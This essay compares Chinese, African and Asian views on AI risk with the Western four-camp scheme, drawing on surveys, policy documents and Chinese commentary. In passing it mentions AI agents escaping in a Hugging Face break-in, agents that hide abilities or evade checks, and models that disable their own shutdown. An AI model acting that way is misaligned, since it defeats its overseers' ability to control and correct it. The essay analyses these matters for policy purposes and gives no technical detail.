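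The clearest difference was over a pause in AI development. Corvino and Li asked the students about stopping the development of large AI systems worldwide for at least six months, and 35% were in favour and 43% against. In a 2023 American poll, 58% to 61% were in favour, depending on the wording. Support was also low in a Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing institute that Zeng Yi directs. About 27% supported a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% supported a pause on all research into large models, but 91% wanted compulsory rules on ethics and safety. Many Chinese respondents seem to want strict rules without a halt, which is roughly what their government has chosen.

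A much smaller study, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), asked people in China and Germany to rate statements about AI. The Chinese participants thought it fairly risky for AI to surpass human intelligence, but they all gave misuse by criminals the highest possible rating. This unanimity suggests very few people rated each statement.

None of this shows what the Chinese public thinks now. The student survey took place more than two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, which Chinese state television covered at length.

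### What AI researchers expect

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers with first degrees from Asian universities saw an even chance of this within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North American universities. Under this grouping, a Tsinghua graduate who worked in California counted as Asian. Researchers who expect an early date may also welcome it, so these forecasts don't measure concern about risk.

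In 2023 the same project surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. The Asian group had given almost the same date seven years earlier. The headline forecast combines all regions, so it doesn't show whether Asian researchers still expect human-level AI sooner than North Americans do. Across all regions, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

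A Chinese survey by Zeng's institute found much later expectations than the 2016 survey. It asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI" (强人工智能), and 76% thought it was possible. But most did not expect it before 2050, and Corvino and Li report that about 90% expected it only after 2120. This is very hard to reconcile with the 2016 result of an even chance by 2046. The institute's respondents included students who had probably never published at a leading conference. They may also have had a more distant goal in mind, because "strong AI" covered superintelligence as well as human-level AI. Neither survey is a good guide to what Chinese researchers expect in late 2026, after two years of rapid progress.

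### Who answers, and how freely

Online polls miss people who are seldom online, who in poorer countries are often rural and have little schooling. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries, including mainland China, and says that its Indian results skew towards urban people and those of a higher social class. This probably makes India look more enthusiastic about AI than it is, since Pew found that people who use the internet almost constantly are more likely than others to be excited about AI.

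Brazilian attitudes to AI can look very different depending on the poll. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, Brazilians were nearly as worried as Americans. In Edelman's online poll, 35% of Brazilians said they embraced the growing use of AI and 24% rejected it, compared with 17% and 49% of Americans. The polls asked different questions, so the difference in samples is only part of the explanation. Still, a writer could cite a reputable poll to call Brazil either one of the most hopeful countries or one of the most worried.

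People in China may also hesitate to give answers that the authorities would dislike. Corvino and Li's questionnaire was anonymous, but students had to provide their WeChat IDs to be paid. Most gave answers that suited official policy. About 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% doubted that AI would be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. These answers need not reflect fear, since most Americans also tell pollsters they want AI regulated. In an online discussion of *Survey*, one of the surveyors recalled that the students they met were relaxed and mostly amused to be asked. Caution may affect which questions pollsters ask more than how people answer them. Edelman did not ask Chinese respondents about their political leaning or their leaders' honesty, so they had no chance to say they distrusted their leaders.

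Corvino and Li also had trouble with translation. They found no natural Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI" (AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did), so they wrote "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能) instead. A Chinese student might therefore have thought of the newest chatbot, while an American student thought of AI that would transform society. A question about whether AI is *anquan* would be even harder to compare with an English one, because the word means both "safety" and "security".

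### Why fast-growing countries are more hopeful

One explanation is that people who have recently seen technology quickly improve daily life have good reason to expect further improvement. Ipsos found that excitement about AI seems tied to how people see their economic prospects. According to Asterisk's essay, China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025, and people who had never held a bank card now pay by phone.

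Trust in AI can rise even when people become less hopeful about the economy. According to Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2026), the share of people who expect the next generation to be better off fell 13 points in a year in both China and India, the largest drops of any country surveyed. Yet trust in AI in China rose 9 points between late 2023 and late 2025.

Asterisk gives a darker version of this explanation. More than 24 million Chinese workers had lost jobs in state companies by the end of 1999, and people often blamed those who failed to find new work. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards every new trend because they fear being left behind. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Someone who thinks this way might tell a pollster that AI is beneficial and mean only that people who miss it will be left behind.

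Edelman's figures count somewhat against Xiang's view. Only 36% of low-income Chinese respondents thought that people like them would be left behind by generative AI, compared with 65% of low-income Americans and even 47% of high-income ones. Xiang could reply that people who have already adopted AI no longer expect to be left behind. A pollster could test this by asking people who use AI whether they would still use it if nobody else did.

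In many of the countries, higher trust in institutions tends to go with less worry about AI. Edelman (2026) puts average trust in government, business, the media and charities at 80% in China, 74% in India, 72% in Nigeria and 68% in Kenya, but 47% in the United States and 44% in Britain. People who trust the organisations that will use AI have less reason to fear it. The main exceptions are South Korea and Japan, where trust is only 46% and 38%, yet Pew found that people are much less worried about AI than in the United States.

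The remaining explanation is that people in these countries have heard little about extinction. A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute contrasts the Western habit of presenting AI as a risk with China's national AI plan, which presents it as a way to strengthen the country. Pew also found that people in poorer countries have generally heard less about AI in general. But Brazilians have heard far less about AI than the Japanese and worry far more. Almost everywhere, young adults have heard more about AI than older adults, and they tend to be more excited about it rather than more afraid.

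People who have heard about AI may not have heard the debate about extinction, so these figures are inconclusive. Little exposure to that debate could help explain why so few of the Beijing students feared for the human race. It is less likely to explain why Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, since most people probably think of their phones and jobs when they answer that question. Growth and trust in institutions are better explanations for that view, though nobody has separated their effects.

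## Whether the American and British camps describe these positions

American and British writers usually sort opinion on AI into four camps: people who fear catastrophe, AI ethics critics, accelerationists, and people who see AI as a normal technology. This division depends on four assumptions, each of which fits some Chinese, African or Asian positions poorly.

### The four assumptions on hard cases

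To assign a position to one of the American or British camps, one has to find the people who hold it and read their arguments. This is easy with Yudkowsky or Andreessen and much harder with TC260, the standards committee under China's internet regulator. Its 2026 framework puts development first and also calls for rules on catastrophic risks. Several offices usually influence such a document, so perhaps nobody holds both views the way Yudkowsky holds his.

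The *Qiushi* sentence on human survival is just as hard to attribute. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan thinks no Chinese publication of such standing has used stronger words about existential risk, though other readers may take the sentence as the journal's opinion alone, with no new policy behind it. With official texts, it is more useful to ask who will have to act differently because of them than whose belief they express. By that test, TC260's pages on AI agents matter more, since regulators can measure companies against them.

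Gao Wen wrote early about the risks of AGI but calls development paramount, which does not fit the assumption that people who think AI is dangerous want to slow it down. His views may be consistent, because the pace people want also depends on whether slowing down would make anyone safer and on what they would lose by falling behind. People who agree completely about the danger can still disagree about both of these.

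Many Americans reason like this too. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't either. Someone who accepts this argument shares Yudkowsky's fear but ends up supporting the pace of development Andreessen wants.

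Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, made a more personal version of the argument in a blog post that Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip, and expects AI to do this as well as he does within a year. He sees no point in slacking off or sabotaging the training, because other companies would build the same thing and end his career anyway. He too is helping to build what he fears, though he fears for his work rather than for human survival.

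A government can be concerned about both the present and a future catastrophe. Rwanda's government signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm, and also wants more people to have access to AI. People who sort governments into the American and British camps also assume that the two concerns compete. They do to some extent, since a ministry with three people who understand AI can't assign all of them to everything. But an engineer who can check whether a medical chatbot gives bad advice in Kinyarwanda can also check whether it helps with poisons in that language. A government that puts present needs first also doesn't necessarily agree with the ethics critics, who want communities to be free to refuse AI, since most of these governments want more of it.

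The legal scholar Zheng Ge argues that the problem has always been who possesses the technology and how, not the technology itself. In an interview with the Chinese journal 文化纵横, *4700亿美元蒸发后，美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), he borrows Marx's distinction between machines and their capitalist use. Liu Shengyu similarly fears a society in which a tiny minority has the best AI and everyone else has a much weaker kind, so he wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap.

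One way to test this view is to ask whether a danger would remain if somebody else owned the machine. A monopoly would end if everyone could download and run the best models. The July break-in at Hugging Face might have happened anyway, because a ministry or a cooperative could have trained its agents just as badly as OpenAI did. Zheng, like Zhipu, cites the open model that helped Hugging Face investigate, which is a good argument for openness as a defence but does not explain why the agents escaped. Concerns about catastrophe, in turn, do not cover the danger of concentrated ownership, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence that belonged to one company would remove Yudkowsky's main worry but not Liu's.

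### Six positions in one table

The table gives six positions, as far as one can tell from what each person or institution has said and done. The answers for Rwanda and Singapore are partly inferred from what those countries have signed and paid for.

| Position | How likely is catastrophe? | How fast to go? | Where does the danger come from? | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Serious risk if nobody acts, no figure | No further than developers can show to be safe | Systems that nobody can prove safe, and people who misuse them | Governments, with scientists' advice and an international body |
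| The *Qiushi* article | Possible, even human extinction | Keep developing | AI with its own goals, and countries that keep AI to themselves | All governments, with more say for poorer countries |
| DeepSeek | No public estimate | Fast, towards AGI | "Untrustworthy" agents, according to a company paper | Not stated, though open weights leave much to users |
| Rwanda's government | Enough to sign the Bletchley warning | Faster adoption at home | Misuse and loss of control, but also being left behind | Governments together, with Africa among the leaders |
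| Abeba Birhane | Not her subject | No general limit, but AI should suit local needs | Companies that take data and impose products | The people whose lives AI affects |
| Singapore's government | Enough to pay for research on it | Fast adoption, with safety research alongside | Agents that make mistakes, hide abilities or evade checks | Governments, companies and scientists together |

Yao and Birhane fit existing camps. Yao belongs with those who fear catastrophe, although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and has not demanded a complete halt. Birhane belongs with the ethics critics.

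The American and British camps only partly describe DeepSeek and Singapore. DeepSeek wants to move as fast as any accelerationist, but the Chinese state now owns part of the company, while Andreessen wants the state to leave developers alone. Singapore's government wants businesses to adopt AI and societies to become more resilient, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. But the scientists it brought together treat loss of control as a problem that testers already face, which is closer to Bengio's view.

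The *Qiushi* article and Rwanda's government fit none of the American and British camps. The article comes close to Yudkowsky's view of the danger, but it proposes giving poor countries computing power and training, and does not ask anyone to slow down. Rwanda's government cannot set the pace of frontier research, so its answer about speed concerns hospitals and phone networks rather than training runs in California.

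A blank in the first column does not indicate a low estimate of the risk. Birhane wrote about credit, health care and data in Africa, and counting her as someone who dismisses extinction risk attributes to her a view she did not state. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks, so its leaders may have an estimate they prefer to keep private.

The map works in two of the six rows, but the rows were chosen for variety, so that share doesn't show how often it works in general. It would appear to work much better if Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Zheng Nanning replaced the last three.

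### Where the map fits

The scientists who fear catastrophe form one international camp. On loss of control, a worried professor at Tsinghua has more in common with one in Montreal than with many colleagues at Tsinghua. Western readers have heard of Yao and Zeng, but Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also covers Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, who are less familiar. Several of the Chinese scientists have signed the same statements as Bengio and Russell.

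The camp's ideas also reach Chinese readers fairly intact. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, an AI Frontiers article by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on more than 60 pieces from mainland Chinese media about four recent Western essays on advanced AI. The summaries were generally urgent and credible, but they often avoided sensitive subjects such as rivalry with the United States and control by the Communist Party. Chinese readers may therefore learn much more about why an AI might escape control than about who would control it if it didn't.

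Some officials and advisers now talk like this camp too. At WAIC in July, a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me", according to Paul Triolo, a contributor to Asia Society's report. Another contributor, Alvin Wang Graylin, found that several people he met there volunteered their support for an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both accounts are stronger evidence of shared vocabulary than of shared fear, but a standard for tests would be useful whatever its supporters' motives.

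China's drive to spread AI through industry resembles the normal-technology view. Lee reports that under the "AI+" plan, the government wants more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as something that can help a huge number of industries, whereas Americans respond to every accident and every mathematical proof by asking whether AGI is close. Kristy Loke, writing for Asia Society, argues that by committing to openness, Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

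The policy scholar Jiang Yuhao comes closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an article in which Jiang points out that enormous spending on AI has not made industries outside technology much more productive. Factory owners had the same experience with early electric dynamos. Jiang also cites Polanyi's paradox, that people know more than they can put into words, to argue that a model that learns from explicit knowledge misses much of what a skilled worker does. He concludes that current models can handle only explicit and highly repetitive work. This conclusion is already out of date, because AI has solved long-standing problems in mathematics, which are explicit but not repetitive.

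Narayanan and Kapoor, however, predict that adoption will take decades because organisations change slowly, whereas China's government plans to reach 90% by 2030. It also gives itself a much larger part in the process than they give any government. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, traces this approach to China's long habit of treating science as a main engine of development and state-building.

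Pursuing wide adoption is also compatible with believing in AGI. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared devoted to building AGI. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human help. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who admits to being an outlier, thinks Chinese companies believe in AGI and recursive self-improvement more than most observers realise.

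Many Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence requires interaction with the physical world, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes. On that view, adoption may be part of how they expect to reach it, because every robot in a factory gathers experience that a better model can learn from. Qian suspects that both countries imagine the kind of AGI their own strengths would produce, since China has a deep robotics industry and America has the chips.

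The "normal technology" label fits China's ministries of industry and planning fairly well but its leading laboratories poorly. Chorzempa says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. That is risky because American companies may not publish what they learn, and a method that keeps one model under control may not work on another.

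### Does the map fail at home too?

One objection is that the camps describe Americans badly too, so none of this is specific to Chinese or African positions. Thorbecke (2026) remarks in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Silicon Valley's leaders keep describing doomsday but can't stop racing to build and sell AI. They often cite China as the reason, although the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. Justen gives other examples in *A guide to the AI tribes*. The man who did most to warn the world of extinction also helped launch Google DeepMind, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, took the same side on an AI bill as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren.

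The objection succeeds against the assumption that people who fear AI want to slow it down. Amodei and Gao Wen are both counterexamples, because both worry about falling behind. The assumption that the danger lies in the technology is not much stronger in America, where ethics critics have long worried about who owns AI.

It is less convincing about documents and access. Amodei signs his essays, so a reader can compare what he says with what Anthropic does and call him inconsistent, which nobody can do with an unnamed committee. American agencies also publish committee documents, so the difficulty comes from reading government documents as if they were one person's essays. It matters more for China because much less of the argument there takes place in public. Rwanda's position is different again because, unlike Anthropic, it has no frontier models that it could stop building.

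The mismatch with the American and British camps therefore comes mostly from being a government or having no frontier AI company of one's own. Being Chinese or African explains little of it. For example, Spain's government would be nearly as hard to place in these camps as Rwanda's.

### What Chinese writers make of the Western camps

Chinese Marxists and legal scholars have written a lot about the American camps, and they rarely accept the camps' accounts of themselves. Zheng Ge thinks the quarrel over speed is really about profit. He discusses Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who called open models "inherently decelerationist" because they reduce the profits that pay for the next frontier model. Ball was half-jokingly surprised that self-described accelerationists applauded open models.

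Zheng answers in 文化纵横 that the word "acceleration" has changed its meaning. He argues that open models slow the growth of a few companies' profits and speed up the spread of AI through the economy, and that steam and electricity contributed to growth mostly by spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same lesson from history, but Zheng uses it to attack monopolies. He is right that spending by three companies is a poor measure of progress. Ball could still reply that someone has to pay for the next invention before it can spread.

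Zheng calls Amodei's position "selective deceleration" (选择性减速), meaning that others always have to slow down. He wrote this before Amodei's September essay, in response to a July post in favor of tighter chip controls, action against copying, and mandatory tests before any model's release. Zheng compares such tests to Britain's nineteenth-century Red Flag laws, which required someone to walk ahead of every motor vehicle. The stated purpose was safety, but he thinks the laws protected the carriage trade. His criticism is fair for chip controls, which restrict China, but weaker for the tests, which would apply to Anthropic too. He does have a point that a large company can afford the tests more easily than a university.

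Zheng also gives a careful history of accelerationism. The British philosopher Nick Land, its source on the right, imagined capital and technology as a machine that assembles itself and eventually discards people. Supporters of the Silicon Valley version, which began in 2022, promise that people will benefit. Zheng thinks both versions treat technology as a force of its own and politics as something that slows it down. The journal's introduction extends this claim to effective altruism, the movement behind much of the work on catastrophic risk. That goes too far, since many effective altruists want the political restraints that Andreessen complains about.

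Lu Zhoulai, a professor at China's National Innovation Institute, makes a more sweeping argument in *技术加速主义不是资本主义未来的答案，而是问题本身* (2026). He begins with the left-wing accelerationists Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, who argued in 2013 that faster technological change could carry society beyond capitalism. He says the American right has since hijacked the idea to rescue capitalism from stagnation. He argues that societies had decades to adjust their institutions in the railway age, but a few American companies gained control of AI models, computing power and data within years. He thinks AI could become capitalism's "perfect detonation point" (完美的爆破点) because profits are concentrated and wages are shrinking.

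The catastrophe Lu fears is therefore social collapse caused by machines that work as intended. None of the four camps fears quite this. The ethics critics share his dislike of monopoly but don't expect it to bring down the system, and the people who do expect catastrophe expect it from machines that disobey. His theory is hard to test, because Marxists have announced capitalism's final crisis many times. It also puts China in a fairly comfortable position. According to the summary printed with his speech, China's state-led development has more non-market tools for managing risk. However, Chinese companies also sell shares and compete for profits.

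According to Cowhig (2026), in *2023: A PRC Marxist Critique of AI Accelerationism*, Lei Yu of Central China Normal University argues that the accelerationists, especially those on the right, thoroughly misunderstand Marx. This criticism would trouble Williams and Srnicek, who claim Marx as an ally, but probably not Andreessen.

Zhou (2026) argues in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* that both sides of the American argument want the power to define danger. When Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on stage in September and called warnings about AI a hoax, Huang thanked him for "seeing through the trick". Nvidia had just reported $96.2 billion in quarterly revenue, $89 billion of it from data centres. Four days later Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Zhou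 also notes that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and that Moskovitz's philanthropy helps pay for research on AI risk.

These are good reasons to check who pays an evaluator, but they do not show that the danger is invented. Zhou's own example of Huang shows that people can also have a financial motive to reassure. Zhou complains that the American public has no part in decisions about its future. The same complaint applies to China, where the public has even less say in what TC260 counts as a risk and where Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu have helped draft the standards.

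### Other ways to sort the positions

Lee proposes that Americans argue about safety and speed, while the Chinese argue about control and speed. She puts the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator on the side of control, and the planning commission and the industry ministry on the side of speed, along with local officials who want data centres and visible results. This explains much that the four camps miss, including how Chen Yixin can list six dangers without ever suggesting slowing down. He worries that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest, which more control would address.

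But the scientists, whom Lee treats as a small separate community, don't fit easily on her axis, and she admits that the two sides overlap in practice. The industry ministry, for example, helped issue the rules on labelling AI content, and the internet regulator supervises TC260. It is also unclear how much "control" can achieve. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. This might work against a company in Hangzhou, but it would not reach copies of an open model on servers abroad, and officials would first have to notice the problem.

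The Lowy Institute commentary contrasts a Western story about risk with a Chinese story about a national mission. This contrast fits governments and their documents, while the four camps do not. But it is based on texts such as the White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights and China's 2017 plan, and both sides' positions have since changed. Trump calls the warnings a hoax, and China's regulators now write about models that disable their own shutdown.

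Asia Times argues that the Chinese are less inclined to fear AI because Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers have long seen intelligence as part of nature and not as humanity's rival. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk suggested to Thompson that the builders of Western AI were shaped by the science fiction they read when young. Such cultural explanations may help explain a country's general mood, but not disagreement within it. Zeng Yi draws on a Ming dynasty philosopher and thinks a superintelligence might destroy people, while Gao Wen comes from the same traditions and wants to press ahead.

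Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, sorts people by the language they use and asks what they stand to gain. He lists fear of a world in which China is the dominant superpower among the main American worries. This helps describe the positions of Trump and Johnson, which the four camps hardly cover. The Chinese fear of American domination could be treated as the equivalent worry. The method works less well in translation, because the word *anquan* alone doesn't show whether an official is worried about accidents, hackers or dissidents.

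A simpler change would be to keep the four questions from the table and drop the camps. The *Qiushi* article could then match Yudkowsky on the danger and Andreessen on the pace, and unanswered questions could be left blank. But four answers are harder to remember than one label, and they are less useful for predicting what a person will think next, which is the main purpose of a good label.

In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that China's leaders reached a turning point on climate change in the late 2000s and came to see it as their own problem. If they cared only about energy security, he says, they would not try so hard to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. He wants AI safety to become a domestic priority in the same way, instead of a foreign demand.

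This distinction helps explain why officials in Beijing rejected Amodei's essay even though TC260's own framework warns of loss of control. Unlike the camps, it also allows for change over time. But the comparison with climate is generous, because China could sell solar panels and electric cars abroad, while a company that delays a training run has nothing extra to export.
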